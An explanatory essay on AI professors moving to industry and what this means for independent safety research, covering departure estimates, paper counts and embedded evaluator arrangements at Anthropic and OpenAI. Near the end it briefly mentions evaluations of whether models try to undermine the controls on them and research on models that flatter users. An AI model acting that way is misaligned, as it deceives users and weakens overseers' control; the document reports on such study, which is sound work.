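Nobody seems to have systematically counted the AI professors who left universities after 2019. Stanford's AI Index adopted Gofman and Jin's measure in 2021, and a news article, *There's an AI brain drain in academia*, gives figures up to 2019. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* still treats the 2004–2018 count as the clearest evidence. The Computing Research Association records how many professors leave for industry, but only for computing as a whole.

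The evidence for later years is mainly reports of individual cases. In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won his field's most prestigious award and announced within minutes that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a *Washington Post* report, describes his move and those of several economists. Zhang lists computer scientists who left the same year, and Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) covers a philosopher's move.

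| Academic | Field and university | Company | University post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematics, Toronto | OpenAI | On leave |
| Chad Jones | Economics, Stanford | Anthropic | On leave |
| Anton Korinek | Economics, Virginia | Anthropic | On leave |
| Alexander Imas | Economics, Chicago | Google | On leave |
| Rahul Jain | Computer science, Southern California | Google DeepMind | On sabbatical |
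| Sanmi Koyejo | Computer science, Stanford | Meta | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Computer science, Illinois | Meta | Not reported |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy, Illinois | Anthropic | On leave, then resigning |

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University. Chandar and Frazier (2026), who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that friends and colleagues have left both universities. Journalists and bloggers write about well-known people, so these cases do not show whether ordinary AI professors are leaving faster than in 2018.

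Most of the people in the table kept a university post, at least at first. Under Gofman and Jin's definition, these are partial departures, even if the person has stopped teaching altogether. A professor on full leave might neither teach nor train graduate students. Before ChatGPT, according to Fortune, leading company laboratories often let established academics keep part-time university posts so they could continue to do both.

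Leave can also become permanent. Levinstein was on leave at Anthropic before deciding to give up his post at Illinois. Zhang reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there because the companies' resources are hard to give up. If Gofman is right about replacements, students may be worst off while the university holds a post open for somebody who will not return.

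Gofman and Jin looked for professors who do AI research. When they checked their coverage, they left out a philosopher, a political scientist and a psychologist whom Stanford listed among its AI faculty. Companies now also hire economists and philosophers to study the effects of AI, and a new count using the old definition would miss many of them. When an economist who studies automation leaves a university, the move may matter to the public without reducing the number of people who can teach machine learning.

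Lists of departures also leave out the people universities hire. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, report that Harvard is trying to fill at least five AI-related faculty posts despite a hiring freeze. Harvard is looking for people who will apply AI to their own work in fields such as the life sciences and ecology, so few of the hires are likely to replace a professor who trained AI researchers.

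## What the figures mean for independent safety research at universities

The studies of movement from universities to companies cover AI researchers in general. Akcigit and colleagues, for example, followed 42,000 researchers but did not count separately those who study safety, meaning how to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody appears to have published a count of the safety professors or safety PhD graduates who have joined companies.

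The general figures could mislead if applied to safety research. If a safety researcher left Berkeley for a non-profit that tests AI companies' models, the payroll study would count her as moving to industry, even though she would still be independent of those companies.

Such moves may be common. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 people who had completed fellowships (short training programmes in AI safety) and found that most of those now working in safety were at non-profits. A rough estimate from the same data is that about 30 former fellows, or 4.5%, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Because it excludes fellows who joined those teams, the estimate doesn't show how many safety researchers the companies hired. The data also cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS, a large fellowship programme, reports in *Apply to MATS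 Summer 2026* that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but not who employs them.

Headcounts of the field are equally rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Its list of technical organisations includes 16 active university groups with roughly 130 people in total. It counts another 90 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. These numbers are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and the author says the company teams may be larger. The list also omits academics who work on safety outside a recognised group. It marks two university groups, one at New York University and one at Oxford, as closed in 2024, but doesn't record where their members went.

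Because there are so few groups, the rate at which their leaders leave matters a lot. In the payroll study, 1.1% of academics aged 40 and over left each year. At that rate, one of 16 group leaders would leave about every six years. Gofman and Jin's count for 2017 and 2018, which includes partial departures, implies a rate of 7% a year. At that rate, about one leader would leave each year, and half the groups would lose their leader within ten years. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the actual one for safety researchers.

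### Safety papers from universities and companies

Counts of papers show what universities still produce. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). It covers papers on generative AI, mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Its broad definition of safety includes any technical or policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more reliable, before or after release.

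| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 795 | 383 |
| Safety papers, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Safety as a share of generative AI papers, adjusted | 12% | 16% |
| Citations per generative AI paper, adjusted | 22 | 78 |

The adjustment divides each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. This reduces the universities' lead from about 2.1:1 to about 1.7:1, because outside co-authors contributed more to the universities' papers than to the companies'. Authors are weighted equally, so the adjusted figures don't show who led the work. Each author also gets only one institution. A Stanford professor with a part-time post at Google counts entirely for one or the other, so the figures miss partial departures.

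Companies devoted a larger share of their output to safety than universities did, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But people cite a paper for many reasons, including that it describes a model they use. A single paper can also change a total considerably. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research by almost three quarters.

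The six universities are a small part of academia, and all are in the United States, so academic safety research as a whole must be much larger than 795 papers. The sample also includes research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from university websites. It may undercount company research too, because Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website and companies may be withholding work. Published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. It also fell at three of the universities, so secrecy is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

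Strauss and colleagues used a language model to decide which papers counted as safety research. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "security" and "evaluation", then had the model check the results and put each paper into one of eight categories. They report no comparison with human readers' classifications. The boundary between safety and ordinary engineering is unclear in this field, so a gap of four percentage points between companies and universities could easily depend on how the model classified borderline papers.

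The difference in topics is probably more reliable. Company research concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Research on bias came mainly from universities. After the adjustment, universities also published 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medical settings, compared with 8 and 9 from companies. Across all generative AI papers, the ratio of university to company papers was only 2.3 to 1.

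Academics gave little attention to harm from AI systems already in use. Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers dealt with any of the areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and copyright. These counts come from keywords, so a paper that mentions hospitals can be counted even if it doesn't study harm. If company researchers moved back to universities and chose topics as other academics do, they would probably add little research on these harms.

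### More papers, few audits

Safety research has grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size over that period, but safety papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total.

Silva and Oduro define safety research much more narrowly than Strauss and colleagues. They count research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and put most work on bias under ethics. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout. Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify the papers, but they checked the results with a second model. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper was really about its assigned field, although much of that agreement could be due to chance. Classification errors are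 unlikely to have produced a thirteenfold rise. A change in vocabulary might account for some of it, if researchers now use "safety" for work they once called "robustness".

Silva and Oduro don't separate universities from companies, but another count partly does. It also uses a language model, and covers three of the same conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of about 2,300 safety papers, 107 were linked to Google DeepMind, 74 to OpenAI and 51 to Anthropic. Together, the three companies were linked to at most about a tenth of the papers. University researchers probably wrote most of the rest, although other companies and non-profits also publish at these conferences.

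The same count used a list of safety organisations and funders. At least one of them was behind 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but most of the recent growth clearly came from people outside the established safety organisations. The list mixes companies, non-profits and academic institutes, so the falling share doesn't show whether universities' output grew or shrank relative to companies'.

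More safety papers have not brought much more outside scrutiny of companies. Silva and Oduro found that 72% of safety papers concern three subjects: how models work internally, how to attack them to find weaknesses, and how to train them to behave. Only 0.8% draw on evidence from systems in use, and 0.4%, about nine papers in six years, audit a system. Audits make up 4.9% of ethics papers, or about 200. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face recognition, the model for outside scrutiny in the *Science* article, would count as ethics under this definition. Assessing whether academics still check company products therefore requires looking at ethics papers as well.

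### Whether safety loses when a researcher joins a company

A move to a company could be good for safety. Companies have the largest models, the records of how people use them and far more computing power than universities. A researcher who wants to change the behaviour of a leading model can do so most directly at the company that trains it.

Some faults may also be impossible to find from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development, or while a company uses the model internally before release. Apollo Research tests models for a living and wants access inside companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. However, it supports giving researchers that access, not necessarily employing them there.

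The claim that safety researchers achieve more at companies is harder to support. Company papers get more citations, but companies may hire people whose work would have done well anywhere. The most important benefit would be safer products, and nobody has measured how much a product's safety improves when a researcher moves to a company. If safety researchers behave like the AI researchers in the payroll study, they publish far less after the move, which leaves outsiders with less evidence to judge by.

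The growth in papers is also somewhat reassuring, since departures plainly haven't stopped academic safety research from expanding, though they may have slowed it. But the number of papers can grow even while a field loses its most experienced people, if enough students and newcomers join.

The opposing argument starts with conflicts of interest. An employee who finds that a product harms its users normally needs the employer's agreement to publish. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to study or publicise results that could reduce sales or attract regulators. The incentive is real, but its effect is hard to measure because unpublished findings can't be counted. Companies do publish some awkward results. Strauss and colleagues themselves cite Anthropic's research on models that flatter their users and a Google DeepMind evaluation in which persuasion scored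 highest among several risks.

Employment may also narrow the questions that researchers ask. The companies' focus on alignment and testing is consistent with this, but researchers who care most about alignment may choose to work at companies because of that focus. A better test would compare the same people's safety research before and after a move, but nobody seems to have done it. The conference papers also concentrate on a few subjects, even though most have no known link to the three leading companies, which suggests that employment is not the only cause. Academics may be following the companies' lead, or both groups may prefer problems that they can score automatically. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics.

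The loss of senior academics is potentially the most serious harm, because the field loses teachers and independent critics at once. Gofman and Jin found that fewer students founded AI startups after tenured professors left, which suggests that departures can affect people years later. Founding a company is different from learning to do research, but it is reasonable to infer a similar effect in small safety research groups. The university groups in the 2025 headcount average about eight people, and many would struggle to continue without their leader.

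The number of senior academics the field needs depends on what universities are for. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier of AI, and should instead judge the quality of research, keep it reproducible and act as a counterweight to private interests. That might require only a modest number of people, but they would need enough skill to challenge the companies' best researchers, and people with that skill are the ones companies most want to hire.

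### Keeping researchers and gaining access

Keeping researchers at universities would not by itself let them examine company systems. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies hold logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models and the results of internal tests. Strauss and colleagues add that when companies do partner with academics, they typically restrict access tightly and require approval before publication.

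Companies began to give some outsiders much deeper access in 2026, but none of those they named were universities. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

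Anthropic's terms for outside researchers are fairly generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

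Even narrow categories can cover the evidence that matters most. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, before and after the new terms came out, to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. They interviewed about 15 employees, examined internal data and concluded that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know about the removal but must trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence, whereas academic research normally lets other people check the evidence for themselves.

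OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Its evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research secured the right to disclose the limits on its work, and soon used it. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's view that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for the team to reach a definite answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project but points out that OpenAI's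 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access.

Outside evaluators can also be close to the companies they examine. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models.

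Professors have friends at AI companies too, and some hope to work there. But a tenured professor who loses access to a company keeps their job and can study something else, whereas an organisation that exists to evaluate companies may have to close if it loses access. This is a good reason to want academics among the evaluators.

The work would be difficult for universities to take on. It takes people away from teaching for weeks or months, and a PhD student can't safely build a thesis on results that a company may delay or cut. These difficulties may be part of why the companies chose specialist organisations, although neither has said so.

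Strauss and colleagues propose a form of access better suited to academic work. Companies would supply records from high-risk uses of their systems, with users' privacy protected. Academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, the companies would get some legal protection, since the records might otherwise help people sue them. Researchers could then study how products affect people without leaving their universities or moving into a company's offices. They would still not see models in development, where Apollo Research expects some of the most serious problems to arise.
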